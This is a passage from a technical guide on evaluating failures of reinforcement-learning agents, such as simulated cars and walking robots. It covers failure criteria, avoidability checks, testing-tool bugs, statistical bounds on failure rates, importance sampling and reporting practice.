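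The published results show that impossible starting poses can't explain all of the median agent's falls. Every agent fails from an impossible pose, so the share of episodes that start in one can't exceed the best agent's failure rate. The best of the five agents fell about once in 180,000 episodes, and the median agent about once in 110,000. Impossible poses can therefore account for at most 110/180, or 61%, of the median agent's falls. At least 39% were avoidable, and the true share may be much higher.

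Another drawback of borrowed starts is that they include only situations a good agent gets into. A robot that has just been pushed hard may be in an awkward pose from which it could still recover, but the collection will contain few such poses. The tested agents had also learned from 1,000 demonstration runs by the agent that supplied the poses. The test therefore measures how agents handle familiar poses more than how they recover from unusual ones.

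### Running a second agent on the same case

After each crash, Kang and colleagues run a second, independently trained agent from the same start. They call this agent a validation policy, and they count the crash only if it completes the task. For each task, they chose the most reliable agent available. In random tests, the validation policies for Mountain Car and BipedalWalker never failed, and the one for CARLA failed in 2.5% of runs.

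If a second agent succeeds from the same start, the task was possible. If both agents fail, the start may have been impossible, or the agents may share a weakness. For example, if neither has learned to give way to cyclists, excluding the starts where both fail removes every collision with a cyclist from the results, although a third agent might have avoided them all. The check is least useful for detecting defects that all current agents share.

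The failure rates limit how many crashes the check can wrongly remove. In CARLA, the tested agent failed in 7.2% of random configurations and the second agent in 2.5%. The check would therefore remove at most 2.5/7.2, or 35%, of the tested agent's failures, and only if the tested agent also failed in every configuration where the second agent did.

Random testing may lose far fewer crashes to the check. In a separate twelve-hour experiment with random starts, 6.61% of CARLA runs produced crashes that passed the check, only slightly below the 7.2% estimated from 1,000 runs. The difference could be chance, because that estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A tool that searches for difficult starts will probably lose more crashes, since the second agent is likely to struggle there too.

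If both agents fail a case, testers can label it undecided, try a third agent or ask a person to drive it, but they shouldn't count it as a pass. They can then report how many cases remain undecided. Suppose one agent crashes in 72 of 1,000 random episodes and the second agent succeeds in 50 of those 72. The rate of avoidable crashes in this sample is then between 5.0% and 7.2%, because the remaining 22 crashes may or may not have been avoidable.

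Some researchers check for avoidable failures without a second agent. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method by Eniser and colleagues that compares how an agent does in a situation and in an easier version of it. If the agent succeeds in the original but fails in the easier version, the agent has a defect, because a solvable situation should stay solvable when it gets easier. For example, the tester might fill in one of the pits on a walking robot's course. The method works only if the change makes the task easier. Removing a parked car from a street gives the tested car more room, but it may also let other traffic go faster.

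### Fault and the attentive driver

Driving evaluations often assign fault for a crash, which is different from determining whether anyone could have avoided it. In nuPlan, the benchmark built from recorded drives, fault depends mainly on the position and movement of the vehicles. The tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary or runs into another road user with its front. It is also at fault in a side collision if it was straddling lanes or had left the drivable area. It isn't at fault if it was standing still or if another vehicle hit it from behind.

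Waymo has developed a method that compares its driving system with NIEON, a model of a human driver who isn't impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The company simulates the same conflict with this driver at the wheel and checks whether the collision still happens. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

The two methods can give different results from each other and from the solvability test. In the table, the car again travels at 15 metres per second and brakes at 7 m/s² with no room to swerve. The attentive driver is assumed to react in 0.8 seconds and needs 28.1 metres to stop. The fastest possible system reacts in 0.2 seconds and needs 19.1 metres. Each episode begins when the danger appears.

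| Collision | Fault under nuPlan's rule | Attentive driver | Fastest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead | tested car | avoids it | avoids it |
| Pedestrian steps out 24 m ahead | tested car | hits the pedestrian | avoids it |
| Pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead | tested car | hits the pedestrian | hits the pedestrian |
| Tested car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind | other car | avoids it by not braking | avoids it by not braking |

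The fault rule needs no second simulation, so applying it to thousands of runs takes little compute. But it can count a collision against the tested car even when no system could have prevented it, and it doesn't penalize needless braking. Avoidability is the better test when the goal is to find defects.

The human model suits a claim that a car drives at least as well as an attentive person. Whether the claim holds depends on the assumed reaction time. If the driver in the table took 1.5 seconds to react, the stopping distance would rise to 38.6 metres, and a collision with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead would become unavoidable. A tester should therefore choose the model before looking at the crashes.

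A comparison with a human driver model can't show that the tested car was already going too fast if the model takes over at the speed the car had chosen.

### When the code supplies the wrong starts

A sound definition of a crash doesn't help if the program runs the agents from different starting states than the tester intended. Mazouni and Gotlieb found this problem in Cooperative Navigation when they reviewed the published MDPFuzz code. MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting states, picks one, changes it slightly and runs the agents from there. The code should have stored a copy of each starting state, but it stored a reference to the state the simulator was using, so the stored state changed as the agents moved.

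The pool therefore filled up with final states, in which the agents had either collided or finished the task. Runs that start from a slightly changed final state tend to be very short. Some may also start with two agents already too close to avoid each other, and a collision from there wouldn't meet the tool's definition of a bug.

The code for this task had a second error. MDPFuzz prioritizes starts where a small change has a large effect on the return. The program calculated the changed start but never loaded it. With only the first error corrected, it would have run the original start twice and measured every effect as zero.

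Mazouni and Gotlieb then compared MDPFuzz with a simpler version of itself. The full tool keeps a changed starting state if it lowers the return or leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states, while the simpler version uses only the return. The full tool found more failures in Cooperative Navigation with the faulty code, as Pang and colleagues had reported, but the simpler version found more once both errors were corrected. The corrected programs also ran fewer than half as many test cases in the same time, presumably because runs were no longer cut short.

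Since the faulty code reproduced the original result, Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the errors were probably present in the original evaluation. This seems likely, but the errors don't explain every difference between the two studies. The simpler version also did better in BipedalWalker and the aircraft task, and the full tool remained ahead only in CARLA. In BipedalWalker, about one mutation in five left the start unchanged, but correcting that made no difference to the results.

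Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the simpler version in the original comparison was still running MDPFuzz's slow calculations. They rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests. The simpler version found at least as many failures in all seven tasks, including CARLA. MDPFuzz still finds real failures, but these results are good evidence that its preference for unfamiliar sequences doesn't help it find more.

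A tester can catch the copying error by having the program save a separate copy of each start and compare it with the pool entry after the run. The program should also apply the failure criterion before the agent's first action and reject any start that already counts as a crash.

### Repeating a crash in a random simulator

A crash may not happen again when the tester repeats the run. Uesato and colleagues describe this with the failure probability of a single start,

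f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),

where x is the start and Z is the randomness that the tester doesn't control. If nothing is random, f(x) is either 0 or 1. Mazouni and colleagues fix the simulator's randomness for this reason, so that each start gives one result.

A test can't always be repeated under the same conditions. Mazouni and Gotlieb report that CARLA randomly selects which way other vehicles turn at a junction, and that they know of no way to control this. The tested car may therefore meet a lorry in one run and an empty road in the next.

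A few clean reruns don't prove that the first crash was an error. If the crash probability f(x) is 0.1, ten reruns will all pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The tester should report how many of the total runs crashed, such as "1 in 11", and keep the recording of the original crash.

Requiring every crash to happen twice would distort the failure rate. The ordinary rate is the average of f(X), the probability of a crash from start X, over random starts. If an episode counts only when a second run from the same start also crashes, the tester measures the average of f(X)². Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of crashing from every start, while another always crashes from 1% of starts and never from the rest. Both crash in 1% of episodes. Under the two-crash rule, the second agent's rate stays at 1% but the first agent's drops to 0.01%, so the first would wrongly appear a hundred times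 safer.

To calculate a failure rate, the tester should count only the first run from each randomly drawn start. Reruns help the tester find the cause of a crash and compare the agent with a second one. If the tested agent crashes in eight of ten runs from the same start and the second agent crashes in one of ten, the tested agent very likely has a real weakness there. If both crash in five of ten, the comparison gives no evidence that the tested agent did worse.

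Randomness makes it harder to define a solvable start. If another driver can swerve into the agent's path at random, even the best policy may have a small chance of crashing. A definition that requires zero chance of a crash would then rule out almost every start in busy traffic. A practical alternative is to count a start as solvable if some policy's probability of failure from that start is below a stated limit.

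### Counting near-identical crashes

Search tools often find the same crash many times. Kang and colleagues still count crashes from different starts separately, because similar collisions can have different causes. For example, a car may hit the same obstacle once because it misjudged the distance and once because it reacted too late. But their rule also separates crashes that differ only by a tiny change in position.

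The CARLA results below are grouped by movement, as for the walking robot, and averaged over five repetitions. All the tools except random testing use some form of guidance, and every crash passed the check with the second agent.

| Method | Crashes in 12 hours | Groups of similar movement |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 188 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 157 | 6.2 |
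| CureFuzz | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into the fewest groups. The standard score for choosing the number of groups only works with two or more, so MDPFuzz's figure of 2.0 could mean that all its crashes were much alike.

The number of groups also depends on what the tester compares. Mazouni and colleagues sorted Lunar Lander runs into a 50-by-50 grid by the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. Their best method found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, but the final states of its failed runs were up to 30% closer together. The crashes after touchdown mentioned earlier may explain this, if the spacecraft landed in many different places but then hit the same edge.

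A developer would probably treat those failures as one defect in how the agent moves after landing, but the grid counts them as many because it records only the first touchdown. The grouping should describe the part of the run where the agent went wrong, and finding that part usually means watching some of the recordings.

Kang and colleagues also found that a larger collection of crashes isn't necessarily more useful for repair. They trained copies of the BipedalWalker agent further on crashes from different tools, then searched for crashes again. After training on 85 crashes from SeqDivFuzz, each of the six methods found fewer crashes, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. After training on 804 crashes from CureFuzz, random testing found 47.8% more. This is one experiment with one walking agent, but it is a good reason not to rank tools by crash counts alone.

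Testers should merge near-identical crashes only when listing defects. A failure rate counts every randomly drawn episode separately, so if a car hits the same kerb in 100 of 10,000 episodes, its failure rate is 1%, even though a developer may have only one defect to fix.

### One crash from the log to the verdict

Pang and colleagues show a crash in CARLA to which all of these checks can be applied. The tested car starts at rest, clear of other vehicles and buildings. It then accelerates without adjusting its steering and hits a fence after five seconds. In the table, the rerun counts, the second agent's result and the comparison with earlier crashes are invented.

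| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the event meet the criterion? | The car hits a fence. The published rule names only vehicles and buildings, so the tester has to have included fences beforehand. | Crash, if the rule includes fences |
| Was the start valid? | The car is at rest and touches nothing, and CARLA accepts the positions. The saved copy matches the start that the program loaded. | Valid |
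| Could the car have avoided the crash? | It could have stayed still, turned left or reversed. | Avoidable |
| Could an agent also have completed the trip? | The second agent reaches the destination from the same start. | Solvable even with a deadline |
| Who was at fault? | The car drove into a stationary object. An attentive driver would have had several seconds to brake or steer. | Tested car |
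| Does the crash happen again? | The tested agent crashes in 9 of 10 reruns, and the second agent in none. | Repeatable |
| Is it new? | Twelve earlier crashes also began with the car driving straight ahead from rest into a barrier. | Same defect, thirteenth example |

The tester accepts the run as a failed test case and adds it to the existing defect. The tester leaves it out of the failure rate, because MDPFuzz generated the starting state by changing earlier ones instead of drawing it at random. If the car had started two metres from the fence at 15 metres per second, the tester would have rejected the case as unsolvable, even though the log would have shown the same collision.

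## How the criterion changes the search for failures and the failure rate

The rarer a failure is, the more episodes a tester needs to find one or to show that the agent seldom fails. Testing therefore takes more episodes when the criterion counts only serious collisions as failures than when it also counts slow trips. But a test that includes slow trips may reveal little about collisions, and it can rank two agents in the opposite order from a test that counts only serious collisions.

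### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails in one episode out of 1,000, so p = 0.001. The chance that n independent episodes contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This is 37% after 1,000 episodes, 14% after 2,000 and 5% after 3,000. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. Even then, an agent right at the limit has a 37% chance of a spotless record. (Their appendix puts the chance of seeing no failure after 2/p episodes above 50%, but its own formula gives 14%.)

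If an agent completes n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate p is the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean episodes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 episodes. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so the same claim then takes about 4,700 or 6,300 episodes.

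These limits hold only if the tester draws each start independently and fixes n in advance. Three thousand reruns from the same start give a limit only for that start.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would then do better not to deploy a car that causes more than one such accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without an at-fault accident. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would be slightly too few, even if its taxis had never caused an accident.

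A milder criterion doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a car completes 3,000 trips without touching anything. Its rate of contacts is probably below 0.1%, and so is its rate of fatal collisions, since every fatal collision is also a contact. That limit is useful for contacts but too high for fatal collisions, because a car that killed someone on nearly one trip in 1,000 would be unacceptable.

Measuring a failure rate takes more episodes than showing that it is low. With n episodes and a failure rate of p, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate near one in 100,000, that takes about ten million runs, which is also the figure *SCARCE* (2026) gives for rare failures of vision and language models.

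A tester might hope to avoid counting failures by estimating the average return with a very large crash penalty. That makes the sampling problem no easier. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of episodes as

n = a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where a is the range of possible returns, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. In the car company's example, a crash makes the range 10⁸ times as wide, so Uesato and colleagues say that the test needs 10¹⁶ times as many trips. The formula ignores how rare crashes are, however. With one crash per 10⁸ trips, the variance of the return is about (10⁸)² × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, which suggests an increase of a few hundred million times. That is still far beyond any practical test.

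### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In random testing, most episodes begin from starts that the agent handles easily. Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2018 to predict which starts are dangerous and test mainly those. But a good agent produces almost no failures for the predictor to learn from. Their humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 test episodes, about as many as its whole training took, would yield only about three falls.

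Earlier versions of the same agent fell far more often, and the training program had already run them. The method uses those runs:

1. During training, the program records each start, how far training had progressed, how much random variation it was adding to the agent's actions, and whether the episode failed. The researchers leave out the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails very often.
2. A small neural network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from a start x.
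3. To find a failure, the tester draws a batch of random starts, runs the agent only on the one with the highest prediction, and repeats this with new batches until a run fails. The batch size was 1,000 for the racing car and 10,000 for the humanoid.
4. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws one random start at a time and keeps it with probability √f(x). The agent runs only on the starts that the tester keeps, and each failure gets a weight that corrects for the selection.

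The weight is the probability of drawing a start in ordinary random testing divided by its probability under the new procedure. This technique is called importance sampling. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of all failed runs).

The racing example from the beginning shows why the correction works. Nine tracks in ten were gentle, with one failure in 10,000 episodes, and the tenth had a hairpin, with one failure in 100. Suppose the predictor knows these probabilities exactly. It keeps 1% of the gentle tracks and 10% of those with a hairpin, or 1.9% of all tracks. For 10,000 runs, the expected figures are:

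| Track | Runs | Failures | Weight per failure | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 4,737 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Hairpin | 5,263 | 52.6 | 0.19 | 10.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 10.9, and 10.9/10,000 = 0.00109, the true failure rate. Random testing would also give 0.00109 on average, but from about 11 failures instead of 53, so its estimate would vary more from one test to the next. The program has to draw about 526,000 tracks to keep 10,000, but drawing a track takes almost no time compared with driving it.

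A poor predictor can make the estimate unreliable, but it doesn't bias it as long as every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of being selected. If the predictor assigns a dangerous track a failure probability near zero, the tester will rarely run that track, and most estimates will be too low. When the tester does run it and the car crashes, that single failure gets a very large weight.

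### What the 2018 experiments found

The table gives the expected number of episodes until the first failure, as the median of five trained agents with the range in brackets.

| Search method | Racing car | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Starts chosen by the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the median saving was a factor of about 3,100. The saving in computing time was smaller because the predictor has to be trained first. Random search took 77 hours on average to make the humanoid fall. Training the predictor took 70 minutes and finding a fall with it took six, so the whole process was about 61 times faster. For the car, it was 27 times faster.

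The predictor helped less with estimating the failure rate than with finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every way the agent fails, while a search can concentrate on one weakness. Coming within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time took 510,000 random episodes, or 15,000 with the predictor. For the car, the predictor reduced the number from 11,000 to 750.

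Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures during training, a simpler method that needs no predictor. For the median humanoid, this took 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all its old failures while still failing from other starts, so rerunning the old ones found no failures and the researchers had to use random starts instead.

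Perhaps the most worrying result is that random testing could not identify the most reliable agent. The researchers saved 50 versions of a humanoid from different points in its training. After 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 versions had never failed. A longer check, with 160,000 episodes for each version, found failures in all but two of the 50, so at least 34 of the 36 clean records were due to too little testing.

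The predictor-based method chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so simply taking the last version would not have been safe either.

These results date from 2018 and come from two simulated tasks. The method also assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. A car that has just learned to drive fast may lose control on a long bend that slower versions took without trouble, and a predictor trained on the slower versions would rate that bend as safe. To guard against this, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the predictor and using the random estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

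The predictor also depends on the criterion, because it learns from the episodes labeled as failures in the training records. If every time-out is labeled a failure, it will learn to pick out long routes. A tester who wants to change the criterion later should keep impact speeds, contacts and arrival times in the records, so the program can relabel the old episodes.

### Newer searches

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for driverless trucks that is much more reliable than most research systems. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple textbook driving model collided in 40.1% of random runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs.

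The researchers then used two methods to search for dangerous errors. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose the errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) trains a generative model, of the kind used to produce images, on the most dangerous error sequences found so far.

| Method | Test episodes | Episodes with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
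|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Each method had used 1,000 episodes for training before these 300, so each used 1,300 in total. The advantage over random testing is still clear. AST produced hundreds of collisions, but they tended to follow one pattern and required errors that were much less probable than those in the DiFS collisions.

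None of the 2,000 random runs ended in failure, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.15% for the truck's failure rate in this scenario. AST's 94.6% is not an estimate of that rate, because AST looked for errors that cause collisions. The 0.15% limit also depends on the assumed errors, which Warner and colleagues set at the worst a sensor specification would allow and did not measure on a real truck.

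He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a method closer to the 2018 one in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They train a risk predictor on a robot's own runs and use it to decide which situations the robot should practise, including terrain for a four-legged robot and pushes for a robot arm. They use its output only to rank situations, not as a probability. They also choose a fixed share of the situations without regard to risk, so that no candidate is ruled out completely. A tester could copy this safeguard, because it also limits how large a weight can become.

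*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines weighted sampling with a search for dangerous starting conditions, and derives a bound on the failure probability that holds for a finite number of tests. This is more useful for a safety claim than an estimate that becomes accurate only with unlimited testing.

### Steering by a score and judging by the crash

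The verdict c is 0 for nearly every run, so it gives little information to guide a search. A continuous score can show whether the search is getting closer to a failure. Suppose a car passes a cyclist at 3 metres in one test, 1.2 metres in the next and 0.4 metres in a third. The verdict is 0 in all three runs, but a search that keeps adjusting the starting conditions to reduce the gap may soon find a collision.

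Warner and colleagues use distance to guide the search in both AST and DiFS. When a run ends without a collision, AST receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the truck and the other vehicles. DiFS trains on the 30% of error sequences that brought the truck closest to another vehicle. Both methods count only collisions as failures.

Of the 300 DiFS runs, nine (3.0%) ended in a collision. Another ten came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, based on the vehicles' speeds at that moment. Including these near misses would raise the count to 19 failures (6.3%). Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine collisions, so counting only planner errors would give five failures (1.7%).

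A score can also help estimate a very low failure rate. *SCARCE* describes subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. In an invented example, one episode in ten brings a car within 2 metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those brings it within 1 metre, one in ten of those within 0.3 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

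If the tester can generate 1,000 independent runs for each stage, 4,000 runs give this rate with a typical error of about 19%. Random testing would need roughly 280,000 runs for the same accuracy. In practice, runs within a stage resemble one another, so the saving is smaller. The tester also has to find a score that leads towards the failure. Uesato and colleagues did not use subset simulation because their only signal was whether a run had failed. *SCARCE* tries to learn a suitable score from data.

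For requirements that involve time, testers can use temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay more than 1 metre from other vehicles" or "arrive within 60 seconds". Each run gets a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For the distance rule, the score is the smallest gap during the run minus 1 metre. When a run has to meet two rules, its score is the lower of the two individual scores.

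Scoring a run by its smallest margin can mean comparing metres with seconds. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 metre from other cars and arrive within 60 seconds. A car that passes another at 1.4 metres and arrives in 55 seconds has margins of 0.4 metres and 5 seconds, so its score is 0.4. A car that keeps 4 metres away and arrives in 59.8 seconds has margins of 3 metres and 0.2 seconds, so its score is 0.2. A search for low scores would favour the second run, which was almost late, over the first, which came closer to a collision. Running a separate search for each rule avoids this problem.

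*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a learned prediction of robustness to guide its search. It also shows why a realistic simulator alone isn't enough. If one starting state in 100 is dangerous, and one run in 1,000 from such a state fails, ordinary sampling needs about 100,000 runs to find a failure.

### When the score misleads

The return is the easiest score to obtain, since every reinforcement learning task has one. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares several searches on well-trained agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. MDPFuzz gives priority to starting states with low returns, among other criteria. The paper's own method, PRT, does not use returns. It spreads its tests evenly but begins with the starting states that a person expects to be hardest, such as those with a high initial speed. The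 table shows the number of tests until the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Random | MDPFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Walking humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

The return doesn't help find failures in Cart Pole, where all passing runs score the same. In Lunar Lander it misleads the search, because many harmless runs that start in the middle of the range also have low returns. In Mountain Car it works well, since the starts that fail lie among others with low returns. Some of the humanoid's failures lie among starts with high returns, and a search for low returns tends to avoid those starts.

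MDPFuzz did well in Mountain Car only if the count leaves out the 2,000 passing runs that the experimenters first gave it to learn from. With those included, it took about as many runs as random testing. PRT needs no such preparation, but it needs a person who can guess where the agent will fail. In Mountain Car the guess was slightly off, which helps explain why PRT did worst there relative to MDPFuzz.

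Some tools also look for novelty. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which favours starts that seem likely to cause a crash or that lead to unfamiliar states. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one neural network to imitate another on the states it has encountered, and treats a large error as a sign of a new state. Neither preference affects whether a run counts as a failure. A run whose return falls below a threshold isn't a failure if nothing catastrophic happens.

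A score that helps guide the search for failures may still be a poor basis for comparing agents. In the ten-hour driving tests by Kuutti and colleagues, the follower trained by imitation never came closer than 23.8 metres to the car in front, and its shortest headway was 1.74 seconds. The follower trained by reinforcement learning came within 7.8 metres, with a shortest headway of 1.11 seconds. Either margin would have favoured the imitation-trained follower, which later crashed far more often than the other against the adversarial driver.

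Using headway to guide the adversarial driver led to real collisions, which revealed that the imitation-trained follower kept accelerating to close a gap even while the car ahead was braking. Ordinary traffic had not exposed this flaw, so a comfortable average margin did not reveal it.

### Two agents, four failure rates

The choice of criterion matters most when agents have different weaknesses. In this invented example, a tester runs two driving agents for 10,000 episodes each, drawing the starting states the same way for both, and sorts each episode by its worst outcome.

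| Worst outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious collision | 12 | 30 |
| Light contact | 60 | 20 |
| Time-out | 300 | 50 |
| Low return only | 900 | 100 |
| None of these | 8,728 | 9,800 |

Four testers now apply four criteria to the same episodes, each wider than the last.

| An episode fails if it has | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Episodes per failure, A | Episodes per failure, B |
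|---|---|---|---|---|
| a serious collision | 0.12% | 0.30% | 833 | 333 |
| any collision or contact | 0.72% | 0.50% | 139 | 200 |
| any of these or a time-out | 3.72% | 1.00% | 27 | 100 |
| any of these or a low return | 12.72% | 2.00% | 8 | 50 |

B fails two and a half times as often as A under the first criterion, but A fails more than six times as often as B under the last. The agents are the same and all four testers counted correctly, so the difference comes from the criteria. A seems to be a slow, hesitant driver that sometimes brushes against things, while B usually drives well but has more serious collisions.

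The ranking reverses as soon as light contacts count as much as serious collisions. This reversal is the least certain result, because two equally good agents would show a difference as large as 72 failures against 50 by chance about 6% of the time. For serious collisions, they would show a difference as large as 12 against 30 about 0.8% of the time. The last two differences are far too large to be chance, but they mainly concern time-outs and low returns.

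A smaller test would make the wide criteria more tempting, because it would contain few serious collisions. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the expected number is 1.2 for A and 3 for B. A would have none in 30% of such tests, and B would have no more than A in about one test in four. The widest criterion would produce a much larger difference, about 127 failures against 20, but that difference doesn't measure which agent hits people harder or more often.

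The criterion also changes which failures a search finds. If the tester searches A at random and stops at the first failure under the widest criterion, the search ends after about eight episodes. It finds a serious collision 0.9% of the time (12/1,272), and 71% of the time it finds nothing worse than a low return. The same search on B takes about 50 episodes and finds a serious collision 15% of the time. A developer who fixes whatever the search finds would mostly work on making A faster, which might well lead to more collisions.

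Training a predictor on the widest criterion would cause a similar problem. The predictor would have plenty of examples to learn from, but fewer than one in 100 of A's examples would be a serious collision. The starts it rated highest would probably be on routes with heavy traffic, where A loses time. If A's serious collisions happen on fast, empty roads, the predictor would direct tests away from those roads.

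The first row should take priority in a decision about safety, with the others considered alongside it. A buyer who wants punctual deliveries on a closed site, where the vehicles move at walking pace, could reasonably use the third row instead. But serious collisions would presumably be rarer on such a site for both agents, so the buyer would need new tests that start on that site.

### What to report with a failure rate

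A statement such as "agent A fails in 0.12% of episodes" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. The following entries, which are also invented examples, would be enough to check the figure or repeat the test.

| Item | Entry for agent A |
|---|---|
| Failure criterion | Any contact with a person, or a collision that changes any vehicle's velocity by more than 10 mph |
| Starting situations | Drawn at random from 500 city routes, half of them in rain |
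| Excluded starts | Those in which the car already touches something, with the number removed |
| End of a run | Arrival, 10 minutes, or 10 seconds after the first contact |
| Agent and simulator | Exact versions, and whether the agent always takes its most likely action |
| Number of episodes | 10,000, fixed in advance, one run per start |
| Result | 12 failures, or 0.12% (95% interval 0.06% to 0.21%) |
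| Other outcomes | 60 light contacts, 300 time-outs and 900 low returns |

The number of episodes matters even when no failures occur. Seeing no collisions is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3% after 100 episodes, but only up to 0.003% after 100,000.

Fixing the number of episodes in advance matters too. A tester who stops at the first failure, on episode N, might report a failure rate of 1/N. For a true rate p, the average of this estimate over many tests is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p). If p is 0.001, the average is 0.0069, almost seven times too high, because early failures give very large values of 1/N that late failures can't offset. Testers searching for a failure should therefore report how many episodes the search took and make no claim about the rate.

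Reports of search results should also state the budget in both episodes and hours. In twelve hours on the two-legged walking robot, Kang and colleagues found 8,026 crashes with random testing and 7,330 with a search tool called QDFuzz. But random testing ran 444,764 episodes in that time and QDFuzz only 131,919, so 5.56% of QDFuzz's episodes were crashes, compared with 1.81% for random testing. These tests used a fast simulator. On a real robot, where each run takes far longer than the computation, QDFuzz might be the better choice. The budget should include any runs that a tool needs for preparation.

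Results may also differ greatly between searches with the same tool. Kang and colleagues ran every tool five times, and the number of crashes that MDPFuzz found in CARLA had a standard deviation of 55% of the mean, so with only one run it could easily have ranked below a competitor. Their study is a good model in most other respects because it states each task's criterion and time limit, how the researchers checked that starts were fair, and the software versions.

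If the tester chose the starts with a predictor, the report has to give the selection procedure, the weights and the unweighted counts. The largest weight is especially useful because it shows how much the estimate can depend on a single run. Suppose 10,000 weighted runs give a failure rate of 0.6%, and one failure has a weight of 50. That run contributes 50/10,000, or 0.5 percentage points, and without it the estimate would be 0.1%.
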